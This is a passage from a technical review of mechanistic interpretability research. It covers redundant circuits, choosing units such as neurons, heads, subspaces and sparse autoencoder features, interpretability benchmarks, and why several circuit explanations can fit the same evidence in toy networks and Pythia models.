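Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for it in the connections of GPT-2 small. They ran several search methods with both noising and denoising, and sorted the connections as in the table above. Those found only with noising were "and" connections, those found only with denoising were "or" connections, and those found with both were sums. They then removed one or two connections leading to the same component. Removing one "or" connection had little effect on the output. Removing one "and" connection did about as much damage as removing two, while for sums, removing two did considerably more damage than removing one. In the indirect object task, almost all the "or" connections into a component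 came from heads with the same function.

This resembles Suzy and Billy's simultaneous throws more closely than backup heads do. Removing one connection doesn't change the signals that arrive through the others, so no backup has to switch on. But Chen and colleagues measured the model's final output, and later components may have compensated for a change in the component that lost a signal. Their sorting also misclassifies some sums unless both searches return about the same number of connections.

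Adding the missing "or" connections did not make circuits significantly more faithful. The theory predicts this, because one connection from each "or" group is enough to reproduce the behaviour. The order in which a program tests the connections can affect which one it keeps, so repeated searches may return different circuits for the same task.

Other evidence fits Mueller's expectation that redundant effects mostly add up. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied how models that process images and text respond when a picture conflicts with what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the answer from training. Ablating all of them changed many answers, and in 85.5% of these cases ablating just one of them would not have changed the answer. Each head still made a detectable contribution, since ablating it alone lowered the answer's margin by between 0.2 and 1.7. Counting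 only changed answers could miss these contributions and suggest overdetermination. How the effect was spread across heads varied by model, and in PaliGemma 3B a single head accounted for about 60% of it.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tests every combination of a small set of neurons on two-step questions. One question, for example, requires a model to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched all 4,096 subsets of them with activations from a simpler question that asked only for the first step. Patching all 12 often changed the model's preferred answer to the result of that step, such as "Simba" instead of "Scar". Among the questions where it did, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10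 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

Patching any one of these subsets of neurons is enough to change an answer, but that doesn't make the model's ordinary answer overdetermined. The neurons' effects were also mostly additive, although subsets did somewhat less on average than the sum of their parts. Patching and ablation can give opposite results about whether a component matters. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which patching any one component is sufficient to produce an effect, while ablating any one of them fails to prevent it.

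The amount of redundancy may also change during training. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) looked for heads that a model cannot do without. In the smallest model tested, it found exactly two shortly after the relevant ability appeared, a previous token head and an induction head. Late in training, ablating any single head could leave accuracy at its normal level of 0.95, and destroying an ability in the larger models required removing three heads together. The study therefore recommends taking circuits apart soon after they form. Either overdetermination or backups could produce the late results. Telling them apart would require removing one head and checking whether the contributions of the others change.

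## Choosing the units of an explanation

Some of the studies of redundancy ablated attention heads, while others removed connections or patched neurons. Their results are hard to combine, because a cause spread over many neurons may belong to a single head. Mueller and colleagues see this as a general weakness of the field. Researchers often speak of mechanisms without defining the causal units that make them up. Most also devise their own tests, and compare a new method only with older ones that use the same unit. Comparing a new search over neurons only with earlier ones can show that the search has improved, but not whether neurons were worth searching.

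Their survey therefore sorts studies by mediator rather than by method, as earlier surveys did. If a circuit search and an alignment search both operate on neurons, both will struggle when the model doesn't store the relevant concept in individual neurons, however different the two methods look. In the 2024 version, Mueller and colleagues called for new mediators that better balance ease of understanding against the compute they require, and for standard evaluations that compare different units. By 2026 they could cite a benchmark that several of them had helped build.

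### Layers, neurons and attention heads

The coarsest common unit is the whole output of a layer, or of the attention block or MLP inside it. GPT-2 small has twelve layers and 24 such blocks, so researchers can test every one, even with a slow method. But a layer's output contains almost everything the model has computed so far. Someone who learns that layer 6 encodes whether the subject is singular or plural still doesn't know how the layer encodes it, or how to change it without disturbing other information. Researchers mostly use layers to narrow the search for smaller units.

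Neurons are much smaller units and still easy to list. The vectors after GPT-2 small's twelve layers have 12 × 768 = 9,216 entries, so testing each one takes 9,216 runs for every pair of inputs. In larger models this becomes slow, and researchers often estimate the indirect effect from a gradient instead:

IE ≈ (∂m/∂h) × (h − h′)

Here h is the neuron's activation, h′ is its replacement, and ∂m/∂h is the slope of the output measure m at h. One forward and one backward pass give the slopes for every neuron. Attribution patching uses these slopes to estimate the effect of each patch, but it fails where the slope changes between h and h′. Suppose m = min(1, h), and the patch takes h from 3 to 0. This lowers m by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. The average slope from 3 to 0 is 1/3, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives the correct drop of 1. Integrated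 gradients approximates this average by measuring the slope at a few points along the way.

A set of neurons can represent more than a single neuron can, but a vector with 768 entries has about 10²³¹ subsets, too many to test individually. Researchers have to build up a set greedily or train a mask, which is a list of weights that determines which neurons to include.

A model has far fewer attention heads than neurons, and heads suit questions about how information moves between tokens. However, a head outputs a whole vector and almost always has several functions, so a large indirect effect doesn't show which function mattered.

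### Superposition and non-linear features

Single neurons mislead for a related reason. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition: a network represents more features than its vectors have entries by giving each feature a direction instead of a neuron. This works as long as only a few features are active at a time. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and three features:

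| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| Digits | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Animal names | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, a later component multiplies the activations by the numbers in that row, adds the products and treats a negative sum as zero. For French text alone, the activations are (1, 0) and the sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only French registers. For French text with digits, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and both features register at half strength. If all three features are present, the activations cancel and nothing registers. Every feature changes the first neuron's activation, so ablating that neuron disturbs all three.

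If networks store concepts this way, researchers should look for directions or for subspaces, which combine several directions. A subspace can hold a variable such as the sum in the adding network, and distributed alignment search (DAS) finds that subspace by training. Each place searched takes a separate training run, so trying all 12 layers of GPT-2 small at each position of a fifteen-token sentence takes 180 runs. The researcher also needs pairs of inputs that isolate the variable.

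There are infinitely many directions, so nobody can test them all. Sparse autoencoders reduce them to a finite list. During training, the autoencoder tries to make this quantity small:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error between the activation vector h and its reconstruction ĥ. Each f is the non-negative strength of one dictionary item, and λ sets the penalty for using items. Training can take more than a day on one high-end GPU, even for a model with under a billion weights, and researchers need a separate autoencoder for each layer.

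Even if a list of directions were perfect, directions could be the wrong units of explanation. Mueller and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues' finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle within a two-dimensional subspace. A single direction can't represent that circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, projecting them onto the line from the circle's center through Monday puts Tuesday and Sunday at the same point. Other features may depend on a vector's length, regardless of its direction, and there is no standard way to search for them.

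| Unit | What it can represent | Usual search | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer or block | Everything computed up to that point, or one block's contribution | Test each one | Mixes many concepts |
| Neuron | One number, seldom one concept | Test each one, or estimate from gradients | Responds to unrelated things |
| Set of neurons | A concept spread over several neurons | Greedy search or trained mask | Too many sets to check |
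| Attention head | Movement of information between tokens | Test each one | Several jobs, and other heads compensate |
| Subspace | A variable in a proposed algorithm | DAS | Finds only what the researcher proposed, and may fit unused directions |
| Single direction | Ideally one concept | Probe or sparse autoencoder | Imperfect reconstruction, and results vary with training |
| Non-linear feature | Circles, lengths and other shapes | No standard method | A flexible search can fit almost anything |

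### Four criteria and three goals

Mueller and colleagues judge units of explanation by their sparsity, generality, selectivity and faithfulness. Small units tend to do better on sparsity and selectivity, and large ones on generality. Neurons, heads and layers are parts of the network, but a direction that researchers find by training a separate model may not be, so it is more likely to be unfaithful.

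Researchers don't measure the four criteria equally well. They often measure faithfulness, though in different ways, and increasingly measure sparsity. Testing generality requires carefully chosen examples that differ from those used to find the explanation. Few studies measure selectivity, because researchers assume that a small, faithful explanation will also be selective. The dog-detecting neuron is a reason to doubt this. A small circuit may include it and still reproduce the model's behaviour on a test set with many dogs.

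The best unit also depends on the goal. Suppose a company wants an explanation of a model's behaviour that shows when its answers to multiple-choice questions are likely to be wrong, but has no hypothesis to start from. Mueller and colleagues would begin with an unsupervised search for directions, such as a sparse autoencoder, because it doesn't need a hypothesis. For this goal, they add a fifth criterion, that people can understand the result. This criterion is the hardest to measure.

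Someone else may want to test whether the model represents truthfulness as a separate concept. The hypothesis already supplies the unit's meaning, so the unit doesn't need to be easy to interpret, and a subspace found by DAS is a better choice. It is faithful in the relevant sense if intervening on it changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. If the hypothesis is slightly wrong, though, the search can fail without revealing the right one. In 2023 Li and colleagues assumed that a transformer trained on the board game Othello would represent each piece as black or white. Nanda and colleagues later found that it represented pieces as "mine" or "theirs", labels that switch every turn.

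The third goal is to localise a behaviour or edit it, for instance to correct a wrong fact. A layer or a set of neurons may be enough, because the editor can intervene there without fully understanding it. The test is whether the edit works on new wordings and leaves other facts alone. Faithfulness means little here, since a successful edit changes the behaviour by definition.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

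It seems natural to find the layer that mediates a fact and then edit it, as Meng and colleagues did in 2022. They added noise to the tokens that name a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored one activation at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring activations in the middle MLP layers had large effects, and the team's editing method, ROME, rewrote weights in one of these layers.

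In 2023 Hase and colleagues tested the assumption behind this procedure and found that they could change a fact by editing weights in layers other than those where tracing had located it. The tracing results were almost no use for predicting which layer was best to edit. Mueller and colleagues therefore warn that causal localisation doesn't always identify the best place for an edit.

One possible reason is that layers add their contributions to the same residual stream. Suppose that the MLP in layer 6 raises the logit of "Paris" over "Rome" by 3.0, and that the MLP in layer 9 contributes nothing (the figures are invented). Tracing correctly points to layer 6. But an editor can rewrite layer 9 so that it contributes −5.0 whenever the text is about the Eiffel Tower. The total is then −2.0, and the model answers "Rome", although layer 6 still contributes its 3.0. Tracing finds the source of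 the existing signal, whereas an editor needs a place from which a new signal can reach the output. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact, and tracing can be right about the ordinary computation even if it fails to predict which edits work.

### Sparse autoencoder features under test

Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's "true features". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests this hope. It calls a set of units canonical if the set is unique, complete and made of items that don't break down further. Most of the evidence comes from eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 items. The paper also uses two autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

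To see what small dictionaries miss, researchers moved items from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. An item that improved the reconstruction had added new information, while one that made it worse overlapped with something already in the small dictionary, which was then represented twice. They couldn't test every combination, so they used the angle between directions to predict which items would add information. Of the 1,536 items in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error rose 0.589 above its usual level, about twice the larger one's rise of 0.293.

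Larger dictionaries kept adding information, but they also split and merged existing items. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues found merging as well, and the training penalty helps to explain it. For example, a small dictionary for three shapes in three colours needs six items, one for each colour and shape, and uses two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine items, including one for "blue square". If blue and square are perpendicular directions of length 1, using both adds 2λ to the penalty. A combined item needs a strength of only √2, so it adds about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours the combined item even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

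To take such combinations apart, the team trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 items. It had 2,304 items and used about four to describe each original one. The item for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. A language model shown the parts picked the original from five descriptions 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The new items also resembled those in smaller dictionaries trained directly on GPT-2.

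The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so the large dictionary is more than a list of combinations. The study covers only two models and leaves out the largest dictionaries, but it shows that two competent researchers can get different units from the same layer by choosing different dictionary sizes. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist.

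Another common argument for autoencoder features is that people can understand them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is also true of a network that has learned nothing. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token, while others had random embeddings too. As a control, they replaced each token's vector in a trained model with fresh noise, so that a token had a different vector each time it appeared.

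For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had a language model write an explanation of each one. They then gave the language model passages with certain words marked and had it judge, from the explanation, whether those were the words that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. In the smallest, the random networks scored lower than the trained one.

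Most features in random networks responded to one token, such as the word "trainers", or to a handful of tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had accurate explanations. A random network preserves much of the information about which token it received, so an autoencoder can correctly find a feature for "trainers" in it. But this means a high average score can reflect the vocabulary of the text instead of anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues don't claim that this is all autoencoders find in trained models.

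Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. First they made artificial data from 3,200 known feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary contains the right features.

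They then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while fixing some of the directions at random values, or allowing them to move only a limited distance from a random start. These versions came close to ordinary autoencoders:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
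| Targeted edits to the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most troubling, because intervening was supposed to separate causal features from merely descriptive ones. The dictionaries for Gemma had 73,728 directions for a vector of 2,304 entries, so a selection procedure has many to choose from even when the directions are random. The limited-movement version is less random than it sounds, because training could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to the starting point. Its success shows that training beyond that limit barely improves scores on the usual tests, not that training was useless.

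### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A fair comparison of units needs the same model, task and test for each. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), sets up two such comparisons, one for circuits and one for locating a single variable from a proposed algorithm. Both have a hidden test set, which for indirect object identification contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

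In the circuit comparison, a method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections upwards. For each circuit C, the benchmark calculates:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A value of 1 means the circuit's output favors the right answer as strongly as the full network's does. The main score is the average distance from 1 across circuit sizes, so zero is perfect, and random circuits score around 0.7. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, attribution patching scored 0.03 when it selected connections and 0.38 when it selected whole components. Part of this gap comes from the scoring rule, which counts a component as including all its outgoing connections. Still, selecting connections is the better way to find a small circuit.

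More exact measurement didn't always help. Actually patching each connection scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small (lower is better) but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, where a gradient-based method scored 0.01. The researchers ran the slower patching method on fewer examples, which may explain its poor score on Qwen-2.5. Patching also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss their joint effects, as Mueller had warned.

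The other comparison covers subspaces, neurons and autoencoder features. One task is two-digit addition, for which the proposed algorithm has a variable for the carried 1. Suppose the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. The source carries nothing, so patching only this variable should change the answer from 42 to 32. In a multiple-choice task, the variable is the position of the right answer. Patching it should make the model choose the letter at the source's position in the base question, whereas patching the answer letter itself should make the model output the source's letter.

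The team trained a mask to select the useful neurons, autoencoder features or principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). The table gives the percentage of interventions that had the predicted result, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Unit | Answer position, Gemma 2 | Continent of a city, Gemma 2 | Carried one, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace found by DAS | 77 (93) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) |
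| Selected neurons | 63 (84) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 52 (81) | 63 (70) | 37 (56) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best on most tasks, and autoencoder features were generally no better than plain neurons. In the best layer for answer position, the features did worse than the whole vector. That task has only 110 training examples, which may be too few to select features from a large dictionary. But features and neurons also scored about the same on the task about cities, which has 100,000 examples. The low scores for the carried one may mean that the models don't use such a variable, or that they store it non-linearly.

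DAS has an advantage on this benchmark because it fits its directions to the variable being tested, while an autoencoder's dictionary is fixed in advance. The benchmark therefore measures how useful units are for testing a hypothesis but not for forming one, which is the main reason Mueller and colleagues give for using autoencoders. The comparisons with random networks and random directions are more relevant to that use, and they weaken the case for trusting a feature just because its label makes sense.

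*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that followed. One entry used another unit, the complete path from an input token to the output. It scored 0.02 (lower is better) for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, so its success on the field's favourite model didn't carry over. In the comparison of variables, one team made significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear projections, which may have found features that linear methods miss. But Sutter and colleagues showed how easily non-linear maps can fit the wrong algorithm, so these projections also need to be tested on networks that can't do the task.

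### Transcoders, weights and regions

Apart from connections and paths, the units discussed so far describe activations at one place in the network, whereas a transcoder describes a step in the computation. It is an auxiliary network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a wide hidden layer in which only a few features are active at once. Researchers can follow a feature through the transcoder's weights, which is difficult in the original MLP because each neuron mixes many features. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders in 2024 to study how GPT-2 small handles "greater than" comparisons, such as completing a range of years with a later date. A transcoder may compute the same output differently from the MLP, so researchers still need to test even a clear path through it in the original network.

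Decomposing the weights avoids using a substitute network. In 2025 Braun and colleagues proposed splitting a network's weights into parts that add up to the original, with each part as simple as possible and only a few needed for any one input. Each part would then be a component of the network itself, whatever directions its activations use. They demonstrated the method on toy networks, where they knew what the parts should be.

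Mueller and colleagues also suggest larger units that span several layers. Researchers could find all the components that matter for subject-verb agreement, treat them as the model's region for syntax, and intervene on that region while the model answers questions. If the answers hardly changed, the model might be relying on word associations instead of sentence structure. A region like this would be hard to describe in detail, but it could help researchers answer a question that they couldn't answer by studying any single neuron or direction.

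Another option is to train models whose neurons each stand for one concept, so that researchers don't have to search for directions afterwards. Superposition suggests that such a model could represent fewer features for its size, so it would perform worse unless it were made larger.

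## Whether the evidence singles out one mechanism

Even after researchers have chosen a unit, a task and a test, several explanations may still pass the test. Consider a network that copies one bit, 0 or 1, through two neurons. Each neuron takes the value of the input, and the output is 1 if their sum is above 0.5. Either neuron still produces the right output when the other is deleted, so a researcher could identify either one alone as a perfect circuit.

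In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if only one value is consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. Often several answers fit the available evidence equally well, and these form an equivalence class. If two neurons carry the same bit, and either one is enough to produce the right outputs, then testing only whether a circuit gives the right outputs by itself leaves a class with three members: the first neuron, the second neuron, and both together. The evidence identifies whatever is true of all three, such as that the circuit contains at least one of these neurons, but it does not identify the first neuron as the circuit. Further evidence can shrink the class. For example, the activations of the full network would show that both neurons carry the bit.

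### Counting explanations in toy networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such ties by training networks so small that a computer could list the candidate explanations and test each one. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They tried two strategies. The first was to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible subgraph as its own network, kept those that made no errors, and tried to label each neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", in a way that fitted its activations. The second was to start from an algorithm for XOR and search for neurons that might hold its intermediate values. They accepted an alignment only if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100%.

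An invented network that is even smaller shows how one circuit can have two interpretations:

h₁ = a + b

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 0.5)

output = 3h₁ − 4h₂

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

h₁ computes "a or b" if it counts as "on" from 1 upwards, and "a and b" if it counts as "on" only at 2. The same choice exists for h₂. One interpretation is that h₁ computes "or", h₂ computes "and", and the output is "h₁ and not h₂". The other is that h₁ computes "and", h₂ computes "or", and the output is "h₂ and not h₁". Both fit every activation in every ordinary run, although they assign different functions to each neuron.

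An intervention can separate these two interpretations. If we run the network on (0, 0) but set h₁ to 1, its value on (0, 1), the output becomes 3, which is closer to 1 than to 0. The first interpretation predicts this change, but the second predicts no change because it treats 0 and 1 as the same value of h₁.

Interventions did not single out one mechanism in the network that Méloux and colleagues trained. They tested two algorithms from the 56 XOR formulas their method could generate, and both passed. Together, the two algorithms had 159 perfect alignments with different sets of activations. The search for circuits found 85 that made no errors, averaging about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

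These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement. The 85 circuits include the full network, and some of the others probably differ from it only by connections that have little effect. The team also counts two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But two different algorithms passed the strictest available test, and that conflict would be real even if the total were much smaller.

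The number of explanations rose steeply with network size. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the medians were 38 interpretations and 8 perfect alignments. With five, they were 910,000 and 3,700, even though the team skipped the largest circuits to save time. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the count. The team had expected this because such a network has less spare capacity. Beyond four functions, the effect was no longer clear.

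They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers had three neurons each, and these layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. The part they searched was about as small as before, so the result is limited evidence about large models.

### 75 circuits for copying a word

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. They kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. If the circuits differed, a researcher might conclude that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms.

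The task is to continue a repeated pattern. Each prompt has six words, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, and the model should produce the sixth. The words are random, so the model cannot rely on their meaning. The team counted how often each word occurs in Pythia's training text and sorted the words into bands, each covering about a 3.5-fold range of frequency. Four bands had enough lowercase words to match for length, with 703 words in each. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to how common they were.

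They found the circuits with ACDC, a program by Conmy and colleagues that patches connections one at a time and deletes those that have little effect. The patches came from corrupted prompts, in which random words replace the five repeated words. They ran three extractions for each of five conditions in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits. In the models with more than 70 million weights, each circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. All 75 circuits did better than random circuits of the same size.

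At first the circuits looked specialised. Two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words also had more connections. To test whether these differences mattered for performance, the team started from a core of connections found in all five conditions, added connections from one band's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others.

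| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Overlap is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The added connections helped other bands 81–97% as much as their own band, whereas the same number of random connections added one to three points. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization", meaning that the circuits look different but do the same thing.

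They describe the added connections as those found in only one condition, and they report elsewhere that such connections contribute almost nothing. But in every model, the gain on the circuit's own band from adding them equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. The test therefore seems to have added everything outside the core, including connections that several bands share. It still shows that whole circuits work nearly as well on other bands, but it is weaker evidence about the connections unique to one band.

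The small advantage on a circuit's own band, about two or three points, was statistically significant in all five models. The team attributes it to the way ACDC replaces signals, because it disappeared when they used zero ablation. That conclusion is uncertain, because zero ablation left the three largest models close to chance, where any advantage would have little room to show.

Connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million weights. Connections found in all five were not enough, keeping only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. Similarly, when the search was repeated within one band, only 21–27% of the connections in Pythia-1.4B appeared in all three extractions, yet the circuits did about as well on one another's prompts as on their own. One would expect this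 if the model has several usable routes and the search keeps a different one each time.

The core that the circuits share contains a disproportionate number of heads that attend to the previous token. In the three largest models, it also contains a disproportionate number of induction heads, which work with previous-token heads to complete a repeated pattern. In Pythia-1B, the core included every head that the team classified as an induction head.

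Another of their experiments is less informative than its scores suggest. They copied the entire residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another, and in the four larger models the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time. This worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By then the residual stream at that position may already contain the answer, in which case the patch would succeed however the model had computed it.

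Some circuits transferred better than others. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. The team's explanation is that the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the circuits for common words. This is supported by the results when they repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement. The circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger on that task, and in four of the five models the imbalance in transfer ran the other way. Circuits again transferred well between frequency bands, and Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits had a statistically significant advantage on their own band (1.9 points).

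A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have detected one. As a positive control, the team trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token of the prompt determines whether to copy a word from the prompt or recall the answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads impaired copying but not recall, and ablating MLPs impaired recall but not copying. The same procedure then found very different circuits for the two rules, with an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 between repeated extractions for one rule. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms that differ as much as attention heads and MLPs, but the team acknowledges that the control does not show that the tests would detect competing mechanisms in a pretrained model.

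The authors list other limits. They studied one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation, and relied mainly on one search program. ACDC also keeps or removes each connection for all token positions at once, so two bands could use the same connection at different positions without the tests detecting it. The bands might also use different features inside the same component. Pythia-70M often fails the task, with accuracy as low as 30% on one band. The results show that the search is unstable and that different subgraphs do the same job, but they do not show that the model contains several fully independent pathways. Researchers would have to ablate several circuits in turn to establish that.

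### Scoring connections or whole components

The usual way of scoring circuits would have hidden much of this. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the search selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection from any component that has at least one selected connection. If an attention head sends signals to 100 later components and the circuit includes two of those connections, edge-level evaluation cuts the other 98, while source-level evaluation keeps them.

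The core in the copying experiment has few connections, but they involve between 48% and 91% of the components in the full circuits. Source-level evaluation therefore restores many connections that the core leaves out. In Pythia-1.4B, the core scored about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M, the difference was 22 points.

These figures apply to the stripped-down core, not to ordinary circuits. Full circuits in Pythia-1.4B already averaged 88% at edge level, so source-level evaluation could have added at most 12 points to that average. A source-level score is a reasonable test of whether a circuit includes the right components, but it is poor evidence that the circuit selects the right connections, and it makes circuits with different connections look alike.

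The choice between components and connections was already a known complication in testing circuits in 2024. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then varied the procedure for Wang and colleagues' indirect object identification circuit. Wang and colleagues had defined the circuit by its connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, which gave the score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the full model's did. The score fell when they used activations from single prompts instead of averages, and also when they ablated every token position instead of the ones that the circuit specifies.

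The circuit's score even depends on whether it is calculated from total logit differences or by averaging the percentages for each prompt. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0 (invented figures). The circuit's total is 4.0 out of 4.5, or 89%, but its percentages on the two prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Averaging the percentages also gave the real circuit a substantially higher score, and on a few prompts it scored tens of thousands of percent. Large errors in opposite directions can therefore average out to a score near 100%.

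Miller and colleagues also used a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew, because a program had compiled its weights from written instructions. At each position, the model outputs the share of the preceding characters that are the letter x. One of its attention heads receives information from the input about token positions, which is the same for every text. This connection belongs in the circuit if researchers test it by setting its signal to zero, which destroys the information, but not if they replace the signal with one from another text, which changes nothing that the model uses. When Miller and colleagues chose the reference circuit to match the ablation, three search methods recovered it perfectly.

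Changing the ablation changes what is being tested, unlike in the toy networks, where researchers fixed the test and still found many answers. A circuit found with zero ablation might include the parts of GPT-2 that make it output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences keeps what those parts contribute on average, so it finds the parts that choose between names. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by stating which ablation they used, though several circuits may still pass the same test.

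### A guarantee of stability

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, tackled the instability itself. Their method wraps around any program that finds circuits:

1. It deletes each example in the dataset with a fixed probability and runs the program on what remains.
2. It repeats this many times, 1,000 in their experiments, and counts how often each component or connection appears in a circuit.
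3. It keeps those that appear in nearly all the runs, rejects those that appear in hardly any, and leaves the rest undecided. Undecided ones do not enter the circuit.

They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, the firm decisions would stay the same after any r changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

Here p is the probability of deleting an example, τ is the share of runs that must agree, and the brackets mean rounding down. Their main image experiments used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 ≈ 1.17, rounded down to one change. The largest radius they mention is 59, which by the same formula requires deleting about 99% of the examples in each run. That is practical only with a large dataset.

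The certified circuits were also smaller. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, they matched the best accuracy of the ordinary method with 58% fewer connections. On ImageNet, a standard photograph dataset, certified circuits in one image classifier reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model. It is strange that the circuits outscored the full model, because an explanation of a model should reproduce its mistakes too. The team tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that gave that class as its answer to every picture would score 100%.

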